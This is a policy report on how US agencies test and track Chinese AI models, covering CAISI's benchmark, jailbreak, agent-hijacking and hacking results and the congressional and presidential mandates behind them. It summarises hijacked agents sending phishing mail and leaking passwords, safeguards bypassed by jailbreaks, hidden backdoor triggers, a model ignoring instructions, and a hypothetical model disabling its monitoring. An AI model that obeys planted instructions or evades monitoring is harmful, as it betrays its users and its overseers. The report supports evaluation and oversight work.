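The security results were worse for DeepSeek. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers when it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read while working, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions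 than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords.

CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. Lutnick credited the Action Plan and said that "American AI dominates".

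CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Across eight benchmarks, CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40 per cent, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent. It did better in mathematics, where it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two tests, which was built from Stanford's competition for school pupils.

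The political results depended heavily on language. When asked questions in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party talking points that CAISI checked for, a rate similar to R1-0528's. The figure was 7 per cent in English, so an American company that tried the model only in English would have noticed little. In Spanish and Arabic the model was hardly censored. CAISI published no jailbreaking or hijacking results for this model, and the later assessments whose results are described below have no section on political content. CAISI has therefore publicly answered the White House's question about party talking points for only three Chinese developers, all in 2025: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Next-80B it included for comparison.

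### Measuring the gap in months

By May 2026 CAISI was reporting its main result as a time lag. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI directly compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks.

To convert benchmark scores into months, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to a large set of results, giving equal weight to each of five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural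 sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task where V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6, which scored 999, would succeed about 75 per cent of the time. But V4 Pro now cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare.

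The next assessment was the broadest of 2026. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) finished testing it on 8 July. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall ability is similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That is a lag of about six months overall and four in hacking. Some of the scores show where the distance lies:

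| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser component | 40.7 | 21.4 | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking puzzles | 70.5 | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78.0 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 81.0 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 95.5 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
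| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100.0 | 98.6 | 97.1 |

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. CAISI tested it in a simulated office containing invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the most effective one for each situation, and never hijacked the model. It then ran software that searches for new attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models did, but fewer than closed American models did.

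GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, even when the testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) with no stated malicious purpose. The safeguards seem to have detected malicious wording rather than dangerous tasks. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

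### Hacking takes over

The later assessments concentrate on hacking. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models did so in an average of 20.

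The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result shows that it could break into a small, poorly protected business once someone had given it a way in.

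In September CAISI assessed GLM-5.3, the newest Chinese model it is known to have tested. It found the model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). In the Anthropic researchers' own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic sells Claude and gains if customers distrust cheap Chinese rivals, but testers outside the company reached similar conclusions about the model's abilities. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,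 researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Because Z.ai had published the weights, none of these testers needed its permission or an intelligence agency.

The House committees drew on these findings to argue that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, above all hacking. Their main example is that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is still a five-month lag, so the gap has shrunk a little, but the capabilities of a five-month-old model have changed more.

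### Doubts about the method

DeepSeek's own figures challenge CAISI's most directly. On the benchmarks in the company's technical report, V4 Pro scores about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, whereas CAISI estimated the lag at eight months. One of the two could be choosing tests that favor its own conclusion.

CAISI replied that it had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also uses some unpublished tasks, which developers can't have trained on. Results on two software engineering benchmarks suggest that this matters. V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 34 points behind on the unpublished PortBench. Similarly, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exceptionally strong scores on the usual tests but also "some brittleness", which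 is what one would expect of a model that its developer had tuned to those tests.

The secrecy of some tests can't explain the whole gap, because the Chinese models are also far behind on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which are public. It seems likely that Chinese models are weaker at long hacking and programming tasks, and that the science and mathematics tests have become too easy to separate the models. A single estimate of the gap in months therefore depends a good deal on the mix of tests. UK AISI separately estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking. This agrees with CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2, but not with its estimate of eight months for V4 Pro across all fields.

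The safeguard comparisons have a different weakness. CAISI tested the American models as the public uses them, with any extra filters the company runs around the model, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use in its own service. CAISI acknowledged that tests through the developers' services could give different results, especially on safeguards. Testing the downloaded model is unfair to Z.ai, but it is the right way to measure the danger, because an attacker can download the model too. The test still understates the danger, because anyone with the weights can remove the model's tendency to refuse, and CAISI tested only models that still had it. The House committees put the cost of removing safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

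Small changes in test set-up also affect the scores. GLM-5.2 got 21 per cent on ExploitBench in one CAISI publication and 24 per cent in another two weeks later. Its mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, but CAISI used the prompt for the final results. To guard against its own mistakes, CAISI also first reproduces some of the developer's published scores. These differences are small compared with a gap of 30 points, but they would matter when comparing models with similar scores.

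The Kimi K3 results warrant more caution. CAISI and its British partner called them preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They also did not name the American models in the comparison. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported averages of 76.2 per cent for the "top, unnamed US models" and 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3. Outsiders cannot check the US average without knowing which models it covers.

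CAISI also belongs to a department whose head, Howard Lutnick, used CAISI's first report to declare that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a reason to read the press releases sceptically. The measurements don't look slanted, since CAISI has since published results that Lutnick is unlikely to have wanted, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

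### What a finished model does not reveal

A test shows only how a model behaves in the situations its testers thought of, which seriously limits the search for backdoors, a risk the White House specifically mentioned. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could run a million ordinary tasks and see nothing wrong, and the House committees warned that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences in behavior in Chinese models. In its main published findings on these models, CAISI neither reports a backdoor nor rules one out.

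Some gaps come from what CAISI has chosen to test. Its published work on Chinese models mostly covers capability, misuse and outside attackers, with little on whether a model stays within its instructions when nobody is attacking it. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which is relevant to loss of control, and anyone with the weights could study this further.

Testing a model cannot answer some questions about its developer. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI listed what Z.ai had published about its own tests in each field, and Z.ai had published nothing on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. Z.ai may not have run such tests, or it may have run them and kept the results private or shown them to Chinese regulators. These possibilities have quite different implications for catastrophic risk, but Z.ai could have released exactly the same model in each case.

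Z.ai disclosed a little more about GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). So somebody at the company had noticed a danger and had the authority to delay a release. Anthropic's researchers later found the safeguards easy to get round. Unlike their tests, a source inside the company could reveal whether Z.ai's engineers had tried hard and failed or had always meant to release on schedule, and what result would have persuaded them to wait longer.

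Moonshot went further in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which there is no known CAISI test. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, described the company's "frank account" of measuring the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reducing it before releasing the weights. Outsiders could then check whether the released model was in fact bad at writing exploits, but not whether Moonshot had kept the more dangerous version, who was using it or how well the company guarded it.

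Testing models is even less useful for learning about a laboratory's emergency plans. If a Chinese laboratory found that a model in training was copying itself to other machines, someone would have to decide whether to shut it down and whether to tell the government. The weights of a model released a month earlier would not show who would make that decision or what they would decide.

CAISI's tests also depend on Chinese companies continuing to release their best models. The House committees noted reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If it does, CAISI will have only older or weaker models to test, and the government will have to rely on the intelligence agencies even for basic facts about what the best ones can do.

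## What Congress has required

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess whether US adversaries are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it has ordered the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to write a strategy for collecting intelligence on emerging technologies. Both orders are in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Neither mentions accidents, safeguards or loss of control in other countries. A House spending bill does cover China's approach to AI safety, but it would assign the work to the State Department.

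The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which Congress sets policy for the armed forces. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills each year, which makes it a good way to pass AI legislation that might not pass alone. They count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 act, many of them meant to speed up the military's own use of AI. The act also contains the Intelligence Authorization Act, which sets policy for the intelligence agencies.

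### The Pentagon's steering committee

Section 1535 gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the committee as made up of "top brass". The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The under secretary for intelligence and security is the only intelligence official among the named members. Congress gave no seat to ODNI, the CIA or CAISI. The secretary can add people from elsewhere in the Pentagon, including the NSA.

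*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) gives the committee six duties. Most concern the Pentagon's own AI or the general direction of the technology, but two are about adversaries. The committee must assess where adversaries are heading in their use of AI, "including any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence". It must also analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and work out ways to defend against it.

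The first of these duties is broader than the public order in NSM-25 because it applies whether or not the adversary has stolen anything. Unlike the AI Action Plan's recommendation, it is also law. The committee can't collect intelligence itself, so it will need the intelligence agencies to supply most of the facts.

The word "pursuit" also raises a question about intentions. To judge whether Beijing is pursuing AGI, an analyst would want to know what Chinese leaders have decided and why, including whether they fear losing control of it. But the committee could satisfy the law by forecasting Chinese capabilities without addressing those fears.

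Congress addressed control of the Pentagon's own systems by requiring the committee's strategy for adopting advanced AI to cover "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" and the ability of humans to override a system. It has not required anyone to find out whether Chinese commanders could override theirs, although a Chinese military system that its officers could not stop would endanger American forces nearby.

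The act doesn't define AGI. According to Lawfare, an earlier version of the bill defined it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Without a definition in the act, the committee can choose its own. Under a loose definition, almost any large Chinese model project would count as pursuit of AGI, while a strict one might let the committee report that no adversary had a serious programme.

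The committee must meet at least once every three months, so it should have met at least twice by October 2026. The deputy secretary must send a report of the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. This is the only document that section 1535 requires anyone to publish. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

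### The intelligence authorisation act for 2026

The intelligence part of US Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has one title on AI and other emerging technologies and another on foreign countries. Six of its sections could produce information about Chinese AI or affect how agencies get it.

| Section | Who must act | Subject, with the act's words | Due | Who receives the result |
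|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6601 | NSA director | Guidance to protect AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries" | No date | Agencies, researchers and companies |
| 6604 | DNI | Rules for removing "the DeepSeek application" from intelligence systems | 16 February 2026 | Intelligence agencies |
| 6623 | DNI | Strategy on "foreign intelligence relating to critical and emerging technologies" | 16 February 2026 | Intelligence, homeland security and appropriations committees |
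| 6706 | DNI | List of Chinese entities that "provide support to the People's Liberation Army" | 16 June 2026, then yearly for two years | Intelligence, defence and foreign affairs committees |
| 6707 | DNI | A manager for "all intelligence collection matters relating to" China | 16 June 2026 | No report required |
| 6708 | DNI, through the National Intelligence Council | Estimate of "advancements by the People's Republic of China in biotechnology" | 18 December 2026 | Intelligence and appropriations committees |

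None of the six mentions foreign safety practice, accidents or loss of control.

Section 6623 comes closest to a general order to collect intelligence on foreign AI. It gave the DNI 60 days to write a strategy for coordinating collection and analysis on emerging technologies across the intelligence community, and then 30 days to send Congress a copy. The section doesn't name AI, though the title it belongs to does. Because it requires only a strategy, the DNI could comply without anyone collecting new intelligence on Chinese laboratories.

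The strategy must also cover sharing intelligence with other departments, including those responsible for regulation, science and public health. Officials in those fields would have good reason to ask about an AI accident abroad, but Congress let the DNI decide whether the strategy should provide for such questions.

Section 6601, a counterintelligence measure, adds to the duties of the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which Congress had covered in section 6504 of the intelligence act for 2025. The NSA must now identify which parts of AI development, if adversaries obtained them, "would contribute to progress made by nation-state adversaries on advanced artificial intelligence". To do this well, it also has to learn what Chinese developers lack. For example, if they already have good training data but struggle to run thousands of chips together, the American methods for doing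 that need the most protection.

The other sections do less to support intelligence collection on foreign frontier AI. The list of organisations that support the Chinese military might include AI developers, but it need not describe what they are building. The China manager could settle disputes over whether a satellite should photograph a data centre or a shipyard, but section 6707 does not give AI priority. The rules on DeepSeek are meant to remove its application from government systems, with exceptions for research that would let analysts keep studying it.

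Congress asked much more about biotechnology than about AI. Section 6708 orders a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence community's most authoritative written judgement on a subject, on Chinese biotechnology, but the act orders none on Chinese AI. It also requires six agencies to name a senior official for biotechnology, tells the DNI to count the staff working on biotechnology threats, and orders a strategy for closing "intelligence gaps" about Chinese investment in American biotechnology. The four sections under the heading "Artificial Intelligence" include no equivalent. Apart from section 6601 and the DeepSeek rules, they deal with the agencies' own use of AI.

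The DNI could broaden the biotechnology estimate, because the law also allows it to cover any significant technology the director considers related. General-purpose models that can help design a pathogen would arguably qualify. But the depleted National Intelligence Council produces the estimate, and it may not have the staff to do more than the law requires.

Congress may have seen less need to order an estimate on AI because agencies were already writing about it in secret. It might also have put a request in the classified material that accompanies the act. Still, the public text is specific about Iran's nuclear programme. Section 6711 revises a monitoring requirement by listing the findings that matter, such as enriching uranium above 60 per cent or deciding to build a nuclear weapon, but the act has no such list for foreign AI.

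### Money for testing Chinese models

A separate spending law supports CAISI's tests. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). The institute was to evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of China's frontier models and estimate the gap between American and Chinese progress.

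This turned part of the AI Action Plan's advice into funded work. Congress had paid for an estimate of the gap, which may help explain why CAISI was reporting its main result as a lag in months by May 2026. The instruction covers what Chinese models can do and how attackers could exploit them, but not what their developers do about danger.

### Bills for fiscal 2027

The bills and amendments below are the main proposals for the next fiscal year. None binds an agency unless Congress enacts it.

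| Proposal | Who would act | Subject | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| House State Department spending bill, H.R. 8595 | State Department | China's AI progress, and US and Chinese approaches to "AI safety" | 180 days after enactment |
| Senate intelligence bill, section 701 | NSA | Sharing intelligence on foreign spying, theft and "other malicious activities" with AI companies | Start within 180 days |
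| Senate intelligence bill, section 708 | The intelligence community's research agency, IARPA | What happens when "an adversarial artificial intelligence system" meets American ones | Start within 90 days |
| Senate intelligence bill, section 709 | DNI, through the National Intelligence Council | Risks of AI exports and of AI agreements with foreign governments | 90 days before each licence or agreement |
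| Moylan amendment to the House defence bill | Commerce Department | China's "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities" | 180 days after enactment, then yearly for three years |

The State Department bill is the only one of these proposals that directly covers foreign safety practice. The House Appropriations Committee sent the bill, *H.R. 8595* (2026), to the full House on 30 April 2026. As The Star described the draft, the department would have to compare American and Chinese approaches to "AI safety, ethical considerations, and security risks". It would also name China's leading AI companies and report on Chinese progress towards AI that can do research on its own and "self-improve performance without human intervention".

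Self-improvement without human help is both a capability and a possible route to loss of control, so a good answer could cover both. However, the drafters asked for an answer in terms of "independent, publicly available benchmarks". Public tests can overstate the abilities of Chinese models, as CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest. Benchmarks also can't measure models that a laboratory hasn't released, and signs of self-improvement would probably appear first in those models.

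The reported wording doesn't require any intelligence agency to collect intelligence for the report. A diplomat could write the safety comparison from published Chinese regulations and company statements. Even that would be a start, since no earlier public directive required a safety comparison.

The same draft would fund work on "verification frameworks" for advanced AI development by foreign adversaries, with possible international agreements in mind. To verify a limit on training runs, for instance, inspectors would need a way to tell how a data centre was using its chips. Work on that problem would help show how much intelligence agencies could find out on their own.

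Section 709 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a Senate bill, would require the National Intelligence Council to assess the risks of any AI agreement with a foreign government at least 90 days before the United States joined it. If the agreement were with China to limit dangerous models, a sensible assessment would cover the posture of Chinese laboratories, including whether they were able and willing to keep to the limits.

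Section 709's list of required topics is almost entirely about exports. It covers the receiving country's export controls, its ties to China and Russia, leaks of American technology, and the likely uses of what it receives, including surveillance. The section would also place a heavy burden on the council, which would have to produce an assessment before every export licence for advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or American model weights.

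The pilot programme in section 701 would pass intelligence to American AI companies that work for the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The bill lists the threats: misuse of American AI, break-ins, sabotage and the extraction of a model's abilities to improve a foreign one. The last covers distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. Companies could use the intelligence only to deal with malicious foreign activity. If the NSA learned that a Chinese model had escaped its operators' control by accident during training, an American laboratory about to train a similar model would want to know. It is unclear whether the programme would allow the NSA to tell it.

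The Senate committee's section 707 would have IARPA study how US intelligence agencies' use of AI might contribute to "inadvertent escalation" with another country, for example through a misread satellite image. The study would not have to cover the same mistake by a Chinese agency.

The Senate bill would also narrow the legal definition of "national intelligence" to intelligence involving foreign threats to the United States, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). This change is less conspicuous but could matter more. A careless foreign laboratory can be a threat without meaning any harm, so the new definition need not exclude it, but an official who wanted to study one might first have to convince others that it counts as a threat.

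The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed the House's own intelligence bill on 20 July. According to the committee's summary, the bill would strengthen requirements for sharing information on "AI threats and safety", but the summary does not specify whose safety. Its other AI items concern American agencies, such as more money for their access to frontier models and a chief AI officer for the intelligence community. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) noted that the unclassified bill gave no details of the extra money. The bill would also require the DNI to tell Congress how much agencies spend on open-source intelligence, which they gather from public material, and how many people work on it. This could matter for foreign AI because Chinese developers' papers and technical reports are an obvious place to look for their safety work.

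Two other proposals are about capabilities. Moylan's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed the yearly Commerce Department reports on Chinese AI. *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of requests from the advocacy group With Honor, includes adding "progress toward artificial general intelligence" to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. That change would be easy because the report already has staff, a deadline and readers.

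### Instructions outside the statute

Congressional committees also give instructions in the reports they publish with their bills. The instructions are not law, but agencies usually follow them because the same committees oversee their work and help set their budgets. In its August 2026 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee told the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the FBI to set up a two-way exchange of threat information with AI developers. The committee said it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in warning developers about foreign spying. The topics it listed closely match those of the proposed NSA programme and leave out accidents abroad.

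The report's instructions on China's plans in the space between the Earth and the moon are much more thorough. The committee wants an assessment of how well US agencies are placed to collect intelligence on those plans, a proposal for improving the agencies' staffing and collection, and a five-year list of costs. A similar request would be workable for Chinese frontier AI laboratories, but the committee did not make one in the public report.

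The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* records what the two intelligence committees agreed in negotiations. Its directions carry extra weight because the act tells agencies to treat it like a statement from a formal House–Senate conference. Each year's act also has a classified spending schedule with the force of law, so Congress could have funded a large effort to collect intelligence on Chinese AI without any sign of it in the public text.

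### What a statute adds

Trump ended NSM-25 with one sentence, but he cannot end the steering committee himself because only Congress can repeal section 1535. The post of China manager lasts until the end of 2030, almost two years into the next presidential term. In the 2026 act, Congress added technology requirements but also repealed one, a section of the 2022 intelligence act on trends in "technologies of strategic importance".

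A statute also gives Congress a right to any report it requires. The AI Action Plan's intelligence item didn't call for a report, so no one in Congress could demand one under it. If the DNI failed to deliver the strategy on emerging technologies, six committees would know it was late, and some of them could delay funding in response. The committees may be asking a lot of a shrinking office. The Senate bill would authorise $568 million for the DNI's management account in 2027, down from about $679 million in 2026, excluding classified amounts.

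Congress can require publication, as it did for the steering committee's report. The DNI must also post a report on the personal wealth of Chinese Communist Party leaders on a public website within a year of the 2026 act. But Congress did not require the DNI to publish any part of the strategy on emerging technologies, so the public may never learn whether the strategy mentions AI safety. Congress has previously ordered reports on foreign safety, but those concerned Russian nuclear sites.

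## The June 2026 memorandum and the task force led by the intelligence director

President Trump's NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 is the main public mandate in force for collecting intelligence on foreign AI. In section 4(e), he ordered the DNI to give priority to foreign AI technologies, their uses, and foreign AI policies that threaten the United States. The AI Action Plan had only recommended such work, and Congress had asked for a strategy and an assessment, not collection. Trump's order arguably covers how well a foreign developer guards its models, but it probably doesn't cover a foreign government's rules for preventing an AI accident. In October he also put the DNI, Jay Clayton, in charge of an AI task force, whose reported work concerns American companies.

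The order takes up two sentences of a memorandum that is mostly about how the US military and intelligence agencies should buy, test and use AI. These are the parts of the White House text that could affect what the government learns about foreign AI, or who hears about it:

| Section | Who must act | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(d) | Not stated | Classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" | 3 September 2026 |
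| 4(c) | Defence and energy secretaries, DNI, NSA director | Partnerships with companies to protect American AI | 3 October 2026 |
| 4(e) | DNI | Priority for collection and analysis on foreign AI | No date |
| 4(e) | Secretary of state | Strategy for sharing the DNI's findings with allies | No date |
| 5(b) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Reserve of AI experts from outside government | 3 October 2026 |
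| 5(f) | Defence secretary, through the NSA director, and DNI | Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October 2026 |

### Section 4(e), phrase by phrase

The DNI "shall prioritize" the work, so prioritizing it is compulsory, but Trump didn't specify how high foreign AI should rank or which other topics should receive less attention as a result. The obvious way to comply is to raise the relevant topics in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF). If Chinese AI already ranked near the top, the DNI could comply without changing anything.

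Section 4(e) puts one official in charge, which the Action Plan's intelligence item did not do. The DNI must act "in coordination with" the intelligence agencies. But the section sets no deadline and requires no report, so the DNI will have to account for the work only if the president or a congressional committee asks.

Trump asked for "the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". Agencies normally collect information about a technology, so the wording may be imprecise. Taken literally, it would also cover obtaining the technology itself, for instance by buying a Chinese AI chip and taking it apart, or by copying the weights of an unreleased model.

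The order doesn't name a country and isn't limited to frontier AI. The memorandum uses a federal statute's definition of AI, which covers almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, including the software that steers a drone. The DNI could therefore do a lot under the order by assigning more analysts to Chinese drones and face recognition, without learning anything about the next large training run.

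The DNI has to cover every layer of the "AI technology stack", which the memorandum defines as including hardware such as chips and servers, cloud services and networks, data pipelines, models, security measures for models, and applications. The definition covers most of the inputs to a training run, probably including electricity as "related infrastructure", but it doesn't mention money or skilled workers. An analyst who wanted to know which researchers a Chinese laboratory had hired would have to justify the question as a way of understanding its models.

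The phrase "AI applications and uses" covers both the use of AI against Americans by a foreign army or spy service and careless use. Trump asserts in the memorandum's opening section that competitors use military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He offers no evidence, but an analyst could test the claim under section 4(e) by finding out whether Chinese commanders can override their own AI systems.

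The list ends with "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to national security, economic security and strategic competitiveness. The memorandum doesn't define "governance", which people in the field use for companies' internal rules as well as for laws, so the term could include a developer's own policy on when to release a model. A Chinese law that gave the army first use of every new model would clearly qualify. A European law that burdened American companies might also qualify, because it could hurt their competitiveness even if it wasn't intended to harm the United States.

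### Two ways to read the threat condition

The words "that pose a threat" come at the end of a list and could grammatically limit either the whole list or only governance and policies. If they limit the whole list, the order covers a foreign technology or use only if it poses a threat. Otherwise, the DNI must prioritise foreign technologies and uses whether or not they are dangerous.

| Subject | Governance-only reading | Whole-list reading |
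|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in a Chinese developer's data centre | In scope | In scope, since a strong rival affects competitiveness |
| A French company's model for reading X-rays | In scope | In scope only if it could hurt American firms or security |
| How well a Chinese developer guards its weights | In scope | In scope if a theft could harm Americans |
| A Chinese model's results on a loss-of-control test | In scope, as a fact about the model | In scope if the results are bad |
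| A Chinese law giving the army first use of new models | In scope | In scope |
| A Chinese rule that makes developers halt dangerous training runs | Probably out of scope | Probably out of scope |

The governance-only reading seems slightly more natural. There is no comma before "that", and the condition is most useful when it applies to governance, because without it the DNI would have to prioritise every foreign law on AI and privacy. However, in the next sentence Trump tells the secretary of state to share the DNI's findings with allies "to address these threats", as if everything the DNI studied were a threat. American courts have rules of thumb that could support either reading, but a court is unlikely to rule on this one because the memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce it, so in practice the DNI will decide what it means.

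For capabilities, the choice hardly matters. Strategic competitiveness is such a broad idea that any good, cheap Chinese model threatens it.

The choice matters more for safety, because the whole-list reading would skew what agencies look for. Analysts would have more reason to report that a Chinese laboratory guarded its models badly than that it guarded them well, but American officials deciding whether to rely on a Chinese promise would need to know either way. Requiring a threat in advance also creates a practical problem, because analysts usually can't tell whether a laboratory's safeguards are dangerously weak until someone has collected information about them.

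Both readings probably exclude a Chinese rule that makes developers halt dangerous training runs, because such a rule makes Americans safer. An analyst might argue that the rule is a sham or is necessary background to a threat. If China had no such rule, the analyst would have to argue that having no policy is itself a policy. These arguments aren't absurd, but someone would have to make them, and a manager with other priorities would have to accept them.

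### Security measures and the edge of safety

The definition of the technology stack includes "security and cybersecurity measures for AI models and systems", which gives the DNI a solid basis for asking how well a Chinese developer protects its weights. Suppose a laboratory in Beijing withholds a model because it is too good at hacking, but stores the weights on poorly protected servers. A criminal gang could steal them and use the model to attack American hospitals, even though the laboratory meant no harm. The same question applies to any more dangerous version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot withheld. Section 4(e) is the clearest public order under which an agency could try to answer it.

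It is unclear how much more "security" covers. The memorandum defines AI security as protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems". By this definition, which is standard in computer security, a system is secure if outsiders can't copy it or tamper with it and it works when its users need it. Barriers against theft also help contain a misbehaving model, and a model that copied itself to outside machines would breach confidentiality much as a thief would. An analyst could therefore study a laboratory's containment measures as security measures. Tests of whether a model deceives its operators would be harder to include because they don't protect anything from theft or tampering, though their results are at least facts about a foreign model.

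A single safety question can therefore fall under several phrases of the order. Suppose a Chinese model tries to disable its monitoring software during a test. The model's behavior is a fact about a foreign technology, and the locks on the laboratory's servers are a security measure, so the DNI would have a clear basis for asking about both. The laboratory's rule for deciding whether to continue training matters most, but it is governance, which the order covers only if it poses a threat.

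Several of the memorandum's other definitions could also be used to assess the safety of foreign AI, but Trump applied them only domestically. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, and "steerability" is the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. US agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt has both qualities, and must prioritise research on both. They have no matching instruction to find out whether Chinese developers can control or steer their models.

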